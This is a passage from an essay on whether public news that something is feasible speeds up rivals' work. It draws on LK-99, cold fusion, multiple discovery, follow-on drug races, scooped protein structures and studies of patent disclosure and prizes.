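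An Indian group posted a failed replication on 31 July, nine days after the preprints. On the same day a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory posted calculations that many people took as support for the claim. The calculations showed only that the material might have a feature sometimes linked to superconductivity. The next day a video from a Chinese university appeared to show a speck of LK-99 partly floating over a magnet. It became the most watched video on the Chinese site Bilibili, and the chance of a successful replication briefly reached 60 per cent on a prediction market.

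By 15 August more than 15 well-known laboratories had reported finding no superconductivity. The recipe also produces copper sulphide, whose electrical resistance changes abruptly at about 104 °C. This impurity could cause the drop in resistance that the Korean team had taken as a sign of superconductivity. The specks floated because of ordinary magnetism. A German group made pure crystals of the compound and found they were insulators. *Nature* reported on 16 August, 25 days after the preprints, that LK-99 was not a superconductor.

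As with polywater, the claim had been public for some time before anyone responded. A patent application appeared in March 2023, and a Korean journal accepted a paper about LK-99 in April, but few people read either. The July papers came with no new confirmation, but they were in English and free to read, and they spread rapidly on social media. The surge therefore probably had more to do with who heard the news than with the quality of the evidence.

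### From effort to discovery

These surges leave little doubt that an announcement can move scientists to a new problem within days. They can't show that this speeds up real discoveries, because the claimed discoveries were false. To speed up a real one, the newcomers must also have a reasonable chance of success, and France's long delay in developing the hydrogen bomb shows that knowing something is possible and working on it may not be enough.

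Genuine demonstrations may not draw a response of the same size as false ones. Many of the people who built fusion cells in April 1989 were checking the claim, and some expected to refute it. Sceptics have much less to check when they can see a balloon in the sky or a rocket standing on its landing pad, so a larger share of those who respond will be trying to build their own. A count of papers includes work by both believers and doubters, so it overstates how many people a false report convinced, but it is still a fair measure of how many changed what they were working on.

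All three claims were also cheap to try. Polywater required a set of glass tubes in a damp chamber, and LK-99 required a furnace. A cold fusion cell looked simple enough to build in a kitchen, although palladium is expensive and measuring the heat properly was difficult. A laboratory could try any of these without asking for a grant, even if its director thought the claim was probably false. If *V* is large enough and *c* is a few days' work, searching is worthwhile at a *p* of 1 or 2 per cent. A false report of a reusable rocket might have been just as widely believed, but nobody would have started a replication by the following week. News therefore redirects effort more slowly in expensive fields than these cases suggest, because the early response there is more likely to consist of meetings and budget requests.

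These three cases are also famous because they drew such a large response, while many other false claims drew no response. John Tandberg, a Swedish scientist, claimed in 1927 to have turned hydrogen into helium in a cell with palladium electrodes, and applied for a patent. The patent office rejected his application, and Pons and Fleischmann had never heard of him when they began similar work decades later.

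Early confirmations of a false claim can arise by chance. If 100 laboratories test the claim and each has a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken positive result, about five will confirm it, even if all of them are careful and unbiased. Those five also have the most reason to tell the press, while a laboratory that finds nothing may spend another month checking its equipment. The same errors can follow a true demonstration, so a rival's quick announcement may not mean that the rival had already succeeded.

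Belief can make such errors more common. The clearest evidence in Rousseau comes from a different claim. In 1988 Jacques Benveniste and his colleagues in Paris reported that a solution could still trigger a reaction in white blood cells after they had diluted it until none of the active substance remained. They measured the reaction by counting stained cells by eye. When investigators sent by *Nature* kept the counters from knowing which samples were which, the effect disappeared. Repeated counts of the same sample agreed more closely than chance should allow, except in the blind tests. Benveniste's group made the original claim, so this doesn't show how often rivals deceive themselves. But a rival who has just heard that an effect is real may be tempted to recount in the same way.

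Believers in cold fusion blamed failed replications on the wrong electrodes, impurities or too weak a current. When a team from Pons's own university spent more than five weeks in his laboratory and detected no fusion products, Pons suggested that they should have searched harder. Explaining away early failures is often the right thing to do if the effect is real. Nelson's group at Bell Labs carried on after the flashlamp shredded its first reflector and had a laser within weeks. But the confidence that helps a rival persist through such failures will also keep it working too long on an effect that doesn't exist.

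Nobody appears to have measured how much other work these surges displaced. Ackermann compares the growth of the two literatures with that of science as a whole, which shows how unusual the surges were but not what the researchers would otherwise have published. A proper estimate would follow those researchers' other work before, during and after the surge, and compare it with the output of similar scientists who ignored the news. There are only scattered hints of displacement. The director of chemical research at Bell Labs gave the analysis of Rousseau's polywater samples the highest priority, so other people's samples presumably had to wait. True claims can displace work too, as the ruby laser may have displaced work on the caesium laser.

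## How often rivals were already close: simultaneous discovery and drug races

A rival who succeeds soon after a demonstration may have been about to succeed anyway. Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876, the same day as Alexander Graham Bell. Neither man had yet shown a working telephone in public, so Gray's design cannot have come from Bell's demonstrations that summer. If most rivals resemble Gray, those who succeed soon after a demonstration were usually already working in parallel, and demonstrations accelerate hardly anyone.

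In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its ingredients exist, no matter who puts them together. Kelly (2010) quotes one of their examples, the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Given railways and electric motors, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

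The American sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, using a list of 264 cases. In a passage quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. He thought many of these would have been multiples if other scientists had not stopped work when they read the first announcement. That surely happens, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since others might have been working towards any discovery that only one person finished. Merton (1963) also noted that historians, inventors, lawyers and Marxists had repeatedly pointed out that multiples occur.

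Some of Merton's best evidence comes from the chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many of his results unpublished. Later scientists rediscovered them without knowing that anyone had already found them. In about 1773, Cavendish worked out how electrical repulsion weakens with distance, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the law in 1785. Cavendish also had the relation between voltage and current by about 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827. Others reached both results anyway, about 12 and 46 years later, but an announcement by Cavendish could have saved much of that time.

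Lists of multiples often group different inventions under one broad label, which lets more inventors share it. Ogburn and Thomas's claimants for the steamboat include Claude de Jouffroy, whose boat steamed up the Saône in 1783, and Robert Fulton, whose service on the Hudson began in 1807. By then, Fulton knew of several steamboats built by others. Joseph Swan and Thomas Edison both made light bulbs, but Edison's had a high-resistance filament that suited a public electricity supply.

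The lists also leave out discoveries made once, so they can't show how common multiples are. Even the pattern within them may owe a good deal to luck. The historian Derek de Solla Price and later the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that chance could produce something similar. Suppose scientists reach for possible discoveries more or less at random, so that the number who make any particular one follows a Poisson distribution with average *m*. The probability that exactly *k* of them make it is then

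*m*^*k* · e^(−*m*) / *k*!

and there should be *m*/3 times as many triplets as doublets. Merton's list has 179 discoveries made by two parties and 51 made by three, which puts *m* at about 0.85. In that case 37 per cent of all the discoveries anyone made would be multiples, but nobody at all would make 43 per cent of the possible ones. Plenty of multiples can therefore occur in a world where few discoveries are inevitable.

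In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the legal scholar Mark Lemley used the histories of famous technologies to argue that almost every important invention came from two or more teams working independently at nearly the same time. He saw this as a problem for the usual defence of patents, since society gains little by rewarding one inventor if another would soon have delivered the same thing. But his sample is of famous inventions, such as the telephone and the light bulb, so it has much the same weaknesses as the older lists.

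### What a multiple implies about a demonstration

Simultaneous independent discovery shows only that the discoverers did not accelerate one another. Bell's telephone may have greatly helped people who took up telephony after seeing it work, even if it did nothing for Gray's design.

A close second does limit how much the first party's announcement matters, though. Suppose one firm demonstrates a system in January, and a second firm was going to demonstrate its own in March. A doubter who won't start without proof would have had it in March anyway, so the January demonstration brings the doubter forward by at most two months. Yet knowing that the system works could still be worth years to that doubter. News of success can therefore matter a great deal to rivals even when the first maker could have delayed them only slightly by keeping quiet. (The two-month limit assumes that the second firm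 would have gone public, and that people would have believed it and learned no less from it.)

Most lists of simultaneous discoveries also leave out what each discoverer had heard. They record only who made something and roughly when, which is not enough to separate people who began because of the news from those who, like Gray, were already working on it.

### How common multiples are

Counts that include discoveries made only once give much lower rates than 37 per cent. In a 1966 survey that Clancy reviews in *How common is independent discovery?*, 1.2 per cent of 1,947 scientists said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. The rate for patents is lower still, at 0.02 per cent. The US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first between 1998 and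 2014, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same years. That count misses anyone who saw a competitor's patent and never filed.

Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long the world would wait if the first discoverer had never lived. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of making the discovery each year, more likely than not nobody will have made it after 20 years. The yearly chance is probably higher for important problems because more people work on them. Clancy supposes 10 per cent, which leaves only a 12 per cent chance of still waiting after 20 years. The average wait would still be ten years, so an announcement can make a discovery arrive much sooner even when it was almost certain to come eventually.

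Wars and political divisions provide another check because they cut scientists off from one another's results. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the two sides' papers increasingly covered different subjects. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years, until he asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that people there had done a lot of work on such problems. If scientists tended to reach the same ideas without contact, the two sides' work should have diverged less. But these divisions blocked methods as well as news, so we can't use them to isolate the effect of news alone.

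The objection is stronger for famous demonstrations than the 2 to 3 per cent rate suggests. Historians mostly study demonstrations that solved important problems, and rivals usually know which problems are important. The objection is weaker for discoveries whose importance nobody saw beforehand, because few people were looking for them.

### Drugs already in testing

Drug companies leave dated records of how far each rival had got. The first approved drug that works in a new way is called "first in class", and later drugs that work the same way are called "follow-on" or, disparagingly, "me-too" drugs. A new drug normally goes through small phase I trials, mainly to check its safety, then phase II trials in patients, and then large phase III trials to establish whether it works.

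DiMasi and Paquette (2004), in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, studied 72 drug classes whose first drug was approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1960 and 1998. For the 235 follow-on drugs the FDA had approved by the end of 2003, they looked up how far along in development each was when the first drug in its class was approved. Records were incomplete, so each figure below is based on 12 to 42 drugs.

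| First approval in the class | Follow-on drugs already synthesised | Already tested in humans | Already in phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 32% | 17% | 3% |
| 1970s | 45% | 27% | 13% |
| 1980–84 | 85% | 50% | 11% |
| 1985–89 | 100% | 67% | 39% |
| 1990–94 | 100% | 92% | 45% |
| 1995–98 | 100% | 96% | 67% |

In the 1960s, most follow-on drugs did not exist when the first drug in their class reached the market, so their makers could have been responding to it. By the 1990s, nearly all follow-on drugs were already being tested in people by that point. The FDA approved the antibiotic Biaxin on 31 October 1991 and its first follower, Zithromax, the next day. DiMasi and Paquette conclude that companies were racing one another and that few were imitating a proven success.

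Later work from the same group, the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, reached the same conclusion. *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* (DiMasi and Faden, 2011) used patent filings as well as development histories. A third study, in 2015, covered 40 drug classes. *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals* (Mezher, 2015) reports that 66 per cent of the later drugs in classes that began between 1998 and 2011 had entered clinical testing before the first approval. For classes that began between 2005 and 2011, the figure was 90 per cent. According to *Nearly All Later Entrants to Drug Classes Were in Clinical Testing* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2015), all the later drugs had a patent filing somewhere in the world before the first approval, and the first drug approved had often started development later than its competitors.

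Drug companies partly fund the Tufts centre, and their American trade association helped pay for the 2011 study. Critics accuse these companies of wasting money on copies of one another's drugs, so the companies benefit if follow-on drugs turn out to have lost a race rather than copied the winner. The dates of patents and trials are hard to fake, but the result also depends on which drugs the researchers counted.

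The studies are weakest at detecting companies that started work after a rival's drug was approved. DiMasi and Paquette say that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to approval. A company that began work after seeing an approval in 1997 would therefore have had nothing on the market by 2003, and their count would have missed it. For the newest classes, they could count only companies that had started early. They did look for late starters by checking the 1995–98 approvals that had no follower yet, and found a similar drug in trials for only five. They also argue that newcomers have little reason to join a class that already has several drugs. But they did not report a similar search for late additions to their 72 classes.

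The 2015 study gives some reason to think late starters matter. In its full sample, where the oldest classes had been open to followers for up to 17 years, 66 per cent of later drugs had entered testing before the first approval, compared with 96 per cent for the newest classes in the 2004 study. The classes differ, so this isn't proof, but we would expect the figure to fall as late starters have more time to reach the market. The 90 per cent for 2005–2011 comes from classes that were four to ten years old when the 2015 study appeared. A company that began human trials only after the first approval would have struggled to reach the market in that time, so a high figure was likely whatever the rivals' reasons for starting.

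### What rivals knew before approval

Approval is also the wrong date from which to measure the effect of news, because companies and doctors often publish trial results years earlier, and rivals can learn from those results that a type of drug works.

Captopril was the first ACE inhibitor, a type of drug that lowers blood pressure, and the FDA approved it in April 1981. In 1977 Squibb had described how it designed the drug, and by 1978 doctors had reported that it lowered blood pressure in patients. Chemists at Merck built on Squibb's published work to design enalapril, which they described in 1980 and which won approval in December 1985. Merck looks like a competitor in a race by DiMasi and Paquette's measure, since it had synthesised enalapril before captopril was approved, but it was in that race largely because of what Squibb had disclosed.

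A better test would count the rivals that had already made a compound when the first public evidence appeared that the mechanism worked in patients. Using this earlier date can only lower the share of rivals counted as having started beforehand, and it could lower it a lot. If convincing results came out four years before approval, many drugs that were in phase I or II at approval could have begun as responses to those results. DiMasi and Paquette's figures still show that the approval itself came too late to have prompted most 1990s competitors.

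Approval can still influence what competitors do next. They learn what standard of evidence the regulator will accept, and early sales show them how large the market is. Sexton Ward, Van Nuys and Lakdawalla (2021), in *Impacts of First-in-Class Drug Approvals on Future in-Class Innovation*, argue that a first approval raises other companies' estimates of their own chance of approval, even in a field with as many failures as Alzheimer's disease. They were writing while the FDA considered aducanumab, a drug that targets a protein called amyloid. Some of the agency's advisers worried that approval would pull companies back towards amyloid and away from better ideas. Both sides expected approval to redirect research, but they disagreed about whether this would help patients. The paper is mostly theory, and Lakdawalla reports fees or research support from several drug companies, including Biogen,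 which developed aducanumab.

A company whose drug is already in trials must still decide whether to continue. In the 2005–2011 classes, 90 per cent of the later drugs had begun clinical testing by the time of the first approval, but only 57 per cent had begun phase III. The third that were in trials but had not reached phase III still faced the largest and most expensive ones. The first approval may have persuaded some of their makers to continue when they would otherwise have quit, as with the believer in the search model. The studies can't show how often this happened, because they include only drugs that reached the market. Sexton Ward and colleagues estimate that 10 to 14 per cent of drugs entering phase I eventually win approval, so the studies leave out most competitors in any race.

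### Scooped projects

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, keep records that avoid the problem of late dates. A team that has solved a shape uploads it to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, at about the time it submits a paper. The entry stays secret until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, searched the archive for cases in which a second team uploaded the same or a very similar protein before the first team's entry became public. The losers in these races had already finished, so the winner's release did not accelerate them.

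In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine did. Irvine uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013 and Leiden uploaded its own on 3 April. Irvine's entry became public that June and Leiden's in August. As with the booster landings, someone who saw only the public dates could wrongly conclude that the second team was responding to the first.

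Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects. Rivals were close at least this often, since the count leaves out teams that were still analysing their data. Races also cluster on popular proteins. If every protein were equally likely to attract a team, a 5 per cent overlap would imply that fewer than 2 per cent of races had a third competitor, but 5.6 per cent did. This calculation is rough because many of the other projects revisited proteins that somebody had already solved.

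Scientists greatly overestimate how close their competitors are. The 822 structural biologists who answered Hill and Stein's survey put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 per cent on average. The actual rate was about 3 per cent, or 8 per cent for the projects most like the one described in the survey. So recollections that "somebody else was about to do it" deserve some suspicion. Managers at Hughes likewise overestimated how close Columbia was with its caesium laser. Fear of being scooped can speed up work before anyone has demonstrated anything. Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* reports that teams in the most competitive races uploaded their results two months faster than teams working on lower-priority proteins.

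Hill and Stein also examined 1,778 cases in which the losing team had collected its data but had not uploaded a structure when the winner's became public. These teams took 1.4 years longer to go from data to publication than teams scooped after uploading. They included more structures in their papers and wrote more about what the protein does. They were more likely to use a technique that takes a similar known structure as a template, which should have made the remaining work easier. Many apparently chose to write a broader paper rather than publish quickly, since they could no longer be first.

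The 1.4 years probably overstates how much the news slowed them down. Both groups had held their data for similar periods when the winner published, about 1.6 and 1.7 years on average, but only one group had finished by then. The other probably contained slower teams and harder projects, which would have taken longer anyway.

These races also don't test the effect of learning that something is feasible, because no crystallographer doubted that the protein had a shape. The winner's release changed how easy the remaining work was and how much credit was left. Scooped teams could still get a good deal of credit. About 85 per cent of the projects scooped after uploading still reached print, and their papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners', while the surveyed biologists expected 59 per cent fewer. Only 6 per cent of those biologists said they would abandon a finished manuscript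 after being scooped. Teams with unfinished projects may have quit far more often, but a team that gave up before uploading left no entry in the archive.

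## Experiments and statistical studies of disclosure

Experimenters can give the same problem to several randomly chosen groups and control what each group learns about other people's progress. This is the next best thing to observing how ballooning would have developed without the Montgolfiers in 1783. It can also test whether learning that a solution exists speeds up discovery, which the cases of scooped structural biologists can't show because those researchers already knew that their protein had a structure.

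Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, ran an experiment on disclosure on TopCoder, a company that hosts online programming contests. Contestants worked on a problem from Harvard Medical School, which needed a program that could label a large set of genetic sequences quickly and accurately. The researchers randomly divided the 733 people who signed up, from 69 countries, into three groups with similar skill ratings. Each group competed for two weeks, with $1,000 in prizes each week.

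In one group, participants could not see each other's programs until the contest ended. In another, every program became visible to the whole group as soon as its author submitted it, and half the prize money went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used. The third group followed the first group's rules for a week and then switched to the second group's.

| | Code hidden until the end | Code hidden for one week | Code visible at once |
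|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Visible code discouraged people from entering. About 14 per cent of the group that could see everything submitted something, compared with 19 per cent of the first group, and its participants reported working 10 hours instead of 14. But they learned a great deal from one another. Of the 33 people who submitted programs, 30 had opened other people's, and they looked at 34 each on average. They also concentrated on approaches that worked. When approaches were ranked by the best score anyone in the experiment achieved with each, every program in that group used one from the top half.

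These results provide less evidence about the effect of feasibility news than they seem to. TopCoder insisted on displaying everyone's scores throughout, so people in the group with hidden code knew that a rival had reached a certain score but not how. The gap between 71 and 100 therefore estimates what method disclosure adds for people who already have the news. To measure the effect of the news itself, the researchers would have needed another group that could see neither code nor scores.

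The estimate is also rough. There was only one group for each rule, so a single brilliant programmer whose code everyone else then improved could have produced much of the difference in the best score. The people who could see each other's code were also competing for smaller top prizes, so either condition could explain their lower entry rate. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the better final result may not carry over to other problems. They are more confident about the trade-off between effort and reuse, and suggest that early disclosure suits problems where people already know which approach is best.

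### Hearing only that it can be done

People given a puzzle in a psychology experiment normally assume that it has a solution. In the nine-dot problem, for example, they must join nine dots arranged in a square with four straight lines, without lifting the pencil. Hardly anyone manages it unaided. In 1981 Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people that the lines had to go outside the square, and most of them still failed. These people had no reason to doubt that a solution existed, so in the search model *p* was close to 1, but *h* was very low.

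Norman Feather came closer to varying what people believed in an experiment published in 1961. He asked students to trace a line drawing without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice, which was impossible. He told some that 70 per cent of students could do it and others that only 5 per cent could, and he recorded how long they kept trying. Students whose earlier tests suggested that they cared more about succeeding than about avoiding failure persisted longer when they thought the puzzle was easy, as the search model predicts. The more anxious students persisted longer when they thought it was hard, perhaps because failing is less embarrassing when nearly everyone fails.

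Both of Feather's groups, however, had heard that somebody could solve the puzzle. He varied how hard they thought it was, which is closer to changing their estimate of *h* than of *p*. The puzzle was impossible, so, as with cold fusion, he could measure only persistence.

A better experiment would mix solvable and unsolvable puzzles, tell one randomly chosen group which ones somebody had solved, and time both groups on the solvable ones. If five of ten puzzles have no solution, people told which five have been solved can spend twice as long on each of those in the same total time. They should therefore solve more of them by redirecting their effort, without being any better at solving puzzles. The informed group might also persist longer with a solvable puzzle after an hour of failure, so the experimenter would need to record how people divided their time as well as what they solved.

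In place of such an experiment, people often cite the story of George Dantzig. In 1939 Dantzig, then a graduate student at Berkeley, arrived late for a statistics class and copied two well-known unsolved problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. He found them harder than usual but handed in solutions some days later. The story suggests that he might not have tried, or might have given up sooner, had he known that experts were stuck. But Dantzig later became one of the most important mathematicians in his field, so his success may not be typical, and people are unlikely to retell cases in which a student mistook an open problem for homework and failed to solve it.

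The best-known story about the effect of learning only that something is possible comes from sport. On 6 May 1954 Roger Bannister ran a mile in 3 minutes 59.4 seconds, the first official mile under four minutes. The Australian John Landy ran 3:58.0 in Finland 46 days later. In the popular version of the story, runners had believed the barrier was unbreakable, and many others quickly broke it once Bannister had.

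Only a few men ran a mile in under four minutes in the two years after Bannister first did. Three more did so in May 1955, all in the same race in London, bringing the total to five, and a sixth followed in May 1956. Wes Santee, an American many people had expected to be first, ran 4:00.6 within a month of Bannister's race but never broke four minutes.

The world record also shows no sudden change of pace. Between 1913 and 1945 it fell from 4:14.4 to 4:01.4, or about 0.4 seconds a year. Between 1945 and 1967 it fell to 3:51.1, or just under 0.5 seconds a year. At the earlier rate somebody would have reached four minutes in about 1949, about five years before Bannister did. Doubt is one possible reason for the nine years without a new record. Others are that the war had interrupted many running careers and that Swedish officials had banned the two fastest milers, Gunder Hägg and Arne Andersson,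 for accepting money.

Landy is the best case for the popular story. He had been running about 4:02 since December 1952, and had told reporters that the last two seconds were like a brick wall. Within weeks of the news of Bannister's race, he improved by about four seconds. But he had already planned his trip to Finland before that race, because he wanted better tracks and stronger opponents. Chris Chataway, one of Bannister's pacemakers, ran against him in Turku and stayed with him into the last lap, whereas in Australia Landy had usually won by a wide margin. The news, the track and the opponent all changed at once, so we can't tell from one runner's times how much each mattered. Even if the news was decisive that day, Landy had kept coming within about two seconds of the barrier and would probably have broken it before long.

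### Patents published early, late or nearby

Patents offer much larger samples, and governments have occasionally changed how soon or how easily people can read them. Readers of a patent learn both the method and the fact that somebody has made the invention, so studies of patents usually measure the combined effect of the two.

The US patent office used to keep an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventor's Protection Act required it to publish most applications after 18 months, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose early publication, arguing that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions.

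*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compared 316,563 US applications from 1998 to 2003 with their European "twins", applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office. That office had always published applications after 18 months, so the twins show how interest in the inventions would have changed without the new US law on publication. After the law changed, the US patents received 14.7 per cent more citations from later patents in the ten years after disclosure. The average waits for a first, third, fifth and seventh citation fell by 25 to 29 per cent. Companies did not cite their own patents significantly more, as expected, since they already knew about them.

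Some of the shorter wait is nearly automatic, because inventors can't cite an application they can't see. The law brought publication forward by about two years according to the working paper, and by about 1.5 years according to the version that Hegde and colleagues published in 2023. The European twins were public after 18 months both before and after the law changed, so an American inventor who searched the European files could already have found both the news and the method. For these inventions, the law mainly changed how likely American inventors were to come across them. Hegde and colleagues found a larger effect when they used Japanese twins, which Americans would have found harder to read. The response was smallest for patents that an international office already passed on to national offices after 18 months. The LK-99 claim had likewise been public for months in places where few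 people looked.

Hegde and colleagues also compared the wording of patents, and found that the most similar ones became less alike while more distantly related ones became more alike. Applicants also abandoned fewer applications. They attribute these changes to inventors seeing competitors' applications sooner and building on them instead of duplicating them. If so, early disclosure increased follow-on work partly by preventing independent discoveries. A firm that would have reached the same invention a year later would have learned that a competitor had already applied for the patent, and turned to something else. The confident firm in the search model does much the same when the first to succeed takes most of the prize.

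The law does not seem to have discouraged research overall. US patenting rose by about 6.2 per cent, though Hegde and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. They also compared firms by how much the law sped up publication in the fields where they patented. Firms in fields where publication came about 16 months sooner than in others raised their research spending by 4 per cent relative to firms in those other fields. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, a study of biomedical licences under the same law, found that companies signed licensing deals about ten months sooner. These deals are not independent discoveries, because the licensee is paying for the first inventor's method.

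During the Second World War, the American government ran something close to the opposite experiment by ordering that more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in every 25 filed, be kept secret. An inventor who revealed the invention without permission could lose the patent and, from 1941, go to prison. The patent office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from the spring of 1945 for only a few months.

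Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimated the effect of secrecy by comparing secret patents with others in the same technical class and filing year, and testing whether the gap between them depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. For firms outside the government's war-research programme, secret patents from 1945, which were kept secret for less time, were nearly 15 per cent more likely than those from 1940 to receive a later citation. This pattern did not appear among patents that officials considered for secrecy but did not restrict, or among those of war-research contractors, who could ask for permission to disclose secret inventions, especially to military suppliers.

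Gross found that most of the gap between the long-secret inventions and others came from patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and that it faded among later patents. The secret work was not permanently lost, but a generation of follow-on inventions seems to be missing. The evidence is incomplete because American patents did not list citations until February 1947.

To get around this problem, Gross also tracked 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war. Before 1945, other patents and books used the words from secret patents no more often than they used comparable new words. In 1945 their use jumped, and it stayed higher for at least ten years. If many outsiders had been making the same inventions independently, some of these words might have spread sooner. But an independent inventor could have used a different name, or received a secrecy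 order too, so this is only weak evidence that few rivals were close to the same inventions.

Of the patent studies, this one comes closest to removing the news that an invention is feasible, because a secrecy order hid the invention's existence. But the order also hid the method and could keep products off the market, and any of these three effects could explain the missing citations. Secrecy orders also led some of the firms that received them to move to other fields or temporarily stop patenting.

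Evidence from patent libraries comes closer to isolating the effect of disclosing a method. Before the internet, anyone who wanted to search the full text of American patents had to visit the patent office near Washington or one of a few libraries with a complete collection. There were 20 such libraries in 1975, mostly in the Northeast and Midwest, and the government added more until every state had at least one by 1997. In *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021) compared patenting near the new patent libraries with patenting near libraries in the same state that held government documents but no patent collection. Within 15 miles of a new patent library, patenting rose by 8 to 20 per cent, depending on the calculation. Their preferred estimate is 18 per cent, or about 3.2 extra patents a year for every 100,000 people. The effect was much weaker beyond 50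 miles, roughly the limit of commuting distance.

News of these inventions was already in print. Since 1872 the patent office's weekly gazette had carried a short summary and a drawing of each new patent, and *Chemical Abstracts* had summarised chemical patents since 1907. People near a new library could have known what others had invented, though probably few read the gazette. The library added the full description. The effect was largest in chemistry, where patents tend to contain specific, usable information and summaries had been easy to find for decades. This suggests that many chemists had been missing the details, and that knowing an invention was feasible had not been enough for them to work with.

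Most of the extra patents used words that were new to the area but already familiar elsewhere, so local inventors were probably using ideas from other places. Libraries had to apply to join the programme, and a librarian might have applied because local invention was about to increase. Furman and colleagues cannot exclude this, but the librarian would have had to predict the year and the fields of the increase. Patenting near the two kinds of library had also followed similar trends beforehand. Furman and colleagues also describe a study of secrecy orders between 1982 and 2002. It found that patents cited by a secret application received fewer citations from others while the secrecy lasted, as one would expect if publishing the application would have led people to those earlier patents.

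### Prizes and publicity

The Great Exhibition of 1851 displayed thousands of new devices in London's Crystal Palace and drew about six million visits in less than six months. The exhibition should be a better test of the effect of demonstration than a change in patent rules, because inventors could look at working machines without reading a full account of how to make them.

Moser and Nicholas (2013), in *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, compared American patenting in technologies that won prizes at the 1851 exhibition with patenting in exhibited technologies that did not. Patenting then rose by 40 per cent more in the winning technologies. The result held when they controlled for earlier trends in each technology and for patent quality. They also examined technologies described on the front page of *Scientific American*, and concluded that publicity may explain much of the prizes' effect.

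But the winning and losing devices were shown in the same building, where visitors could see that both worked, so the comparison leaves out any effect the demonstration had on both. The 40 per cent measures what a medal and the press coverage added for a device already on public display. It is good evidence for redirection, and it fits the surge after American scientists confirmed polywater, but it can't show how much sooner anyone reached a result after learning that it was possible.

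Judges may also have chosen technologies that were about to grow anyway. Khan (2021), in *Going for Gold*, studied industrial fairs in Massachusetts between 1837 and 1874 and found that prizes had little to do with an invention's commercial success or other signs of its value. Winners tended to come from wealthier and more privileged groups than patentees did. If the London juries were just as poor at judging value, their prizes were closer to randomly assigned, and publicity probably explains more of the later rise. London had different judges and international exhibitors, though, so the Massachusetts findings may not apply there.

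Patent counts also miss most of what was on display. According to *Innovation without Patents*, 89 per cent of the British exhibits in 1851 were not patented. Inventors were most likely to patent products that rivals could easily take apart and copy, and relied on secrecy for the rest. Some of the rise in patents after 1851 could therefore come from inventors who would have made the same things anyway but decided to patent them after seeing the attention the winners got. Patent counts would also miss any rival who rebuilt an exhibit and kept it secret.

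An agricultural competition gives some idea of how much of the extra work is new rather than diverted from other projects. The Royal Agricultural Society of England offered prizes for particular kinds of machine at its annual shows from 1839 to 1939. *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) found that the prizes attracted many more entries and better patents, and that medals were particularly effective. The paper says that inventors moving from other projects explain only part of the increase, while an undated version says that such movement can't explain it. The difference matters because an inventor who moves to a newly fashionable problem may delay a discovery elsewhere. Because the society announced its prizes in advance, they were evidence that a machine was wanted, but not that it could be built.

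### When a rival fails

Drug companies regularly receive news that reveals little more than whether an approach works, and much of it is bad. When a company announces that a trial has failed and drops a drug, competitors learn little about how to make a better one, but they do learn that an approach they may be using has not worked for another company.

Joshua Krieger's *Trials and Terminations* (2021) examined how firms react when a competitor drops a drug. It compared projects before and after the competitor's exit, based on whether they shared the failed drug's disease, its technology or both. When a project shares both, the exit leaves more of the market for whoever succeeds, but it also suggests that the project is less likely to succeed. Krieger found that the second effect was stronger, and that firms with such projects became more than twice as likely to drop them.

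This is some of the best evidence that firms change course because of what a rival's result implies about feasibility. Copying can't explain the reaction, and the commercial incentive was to continue. Some terminations may not be responses to the science, though. Investors and managers may lose confidence after a public failure even when their own project's results look good, and a regulator may give two companies the same discouraging advice.

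A simple calculation, which is not Krieger's, suggests how strongly companies might react to a rival's success. Suppose a company thinks there is an even chance that a drug target is sound, and that a drug succeeds in trials 40 per cent of the time if its target is sound and never if it isn't. One failure by a rival lowers the company's estimate from 50 to 37.5 per cent, while one success raises it to 100 per cent. Under these assumptions, successes are a quarter as common as failures, but each moves the estimate four times as far. If companies abandon projects in response to the smaller change, it would be surprising if they ignored the larger one.

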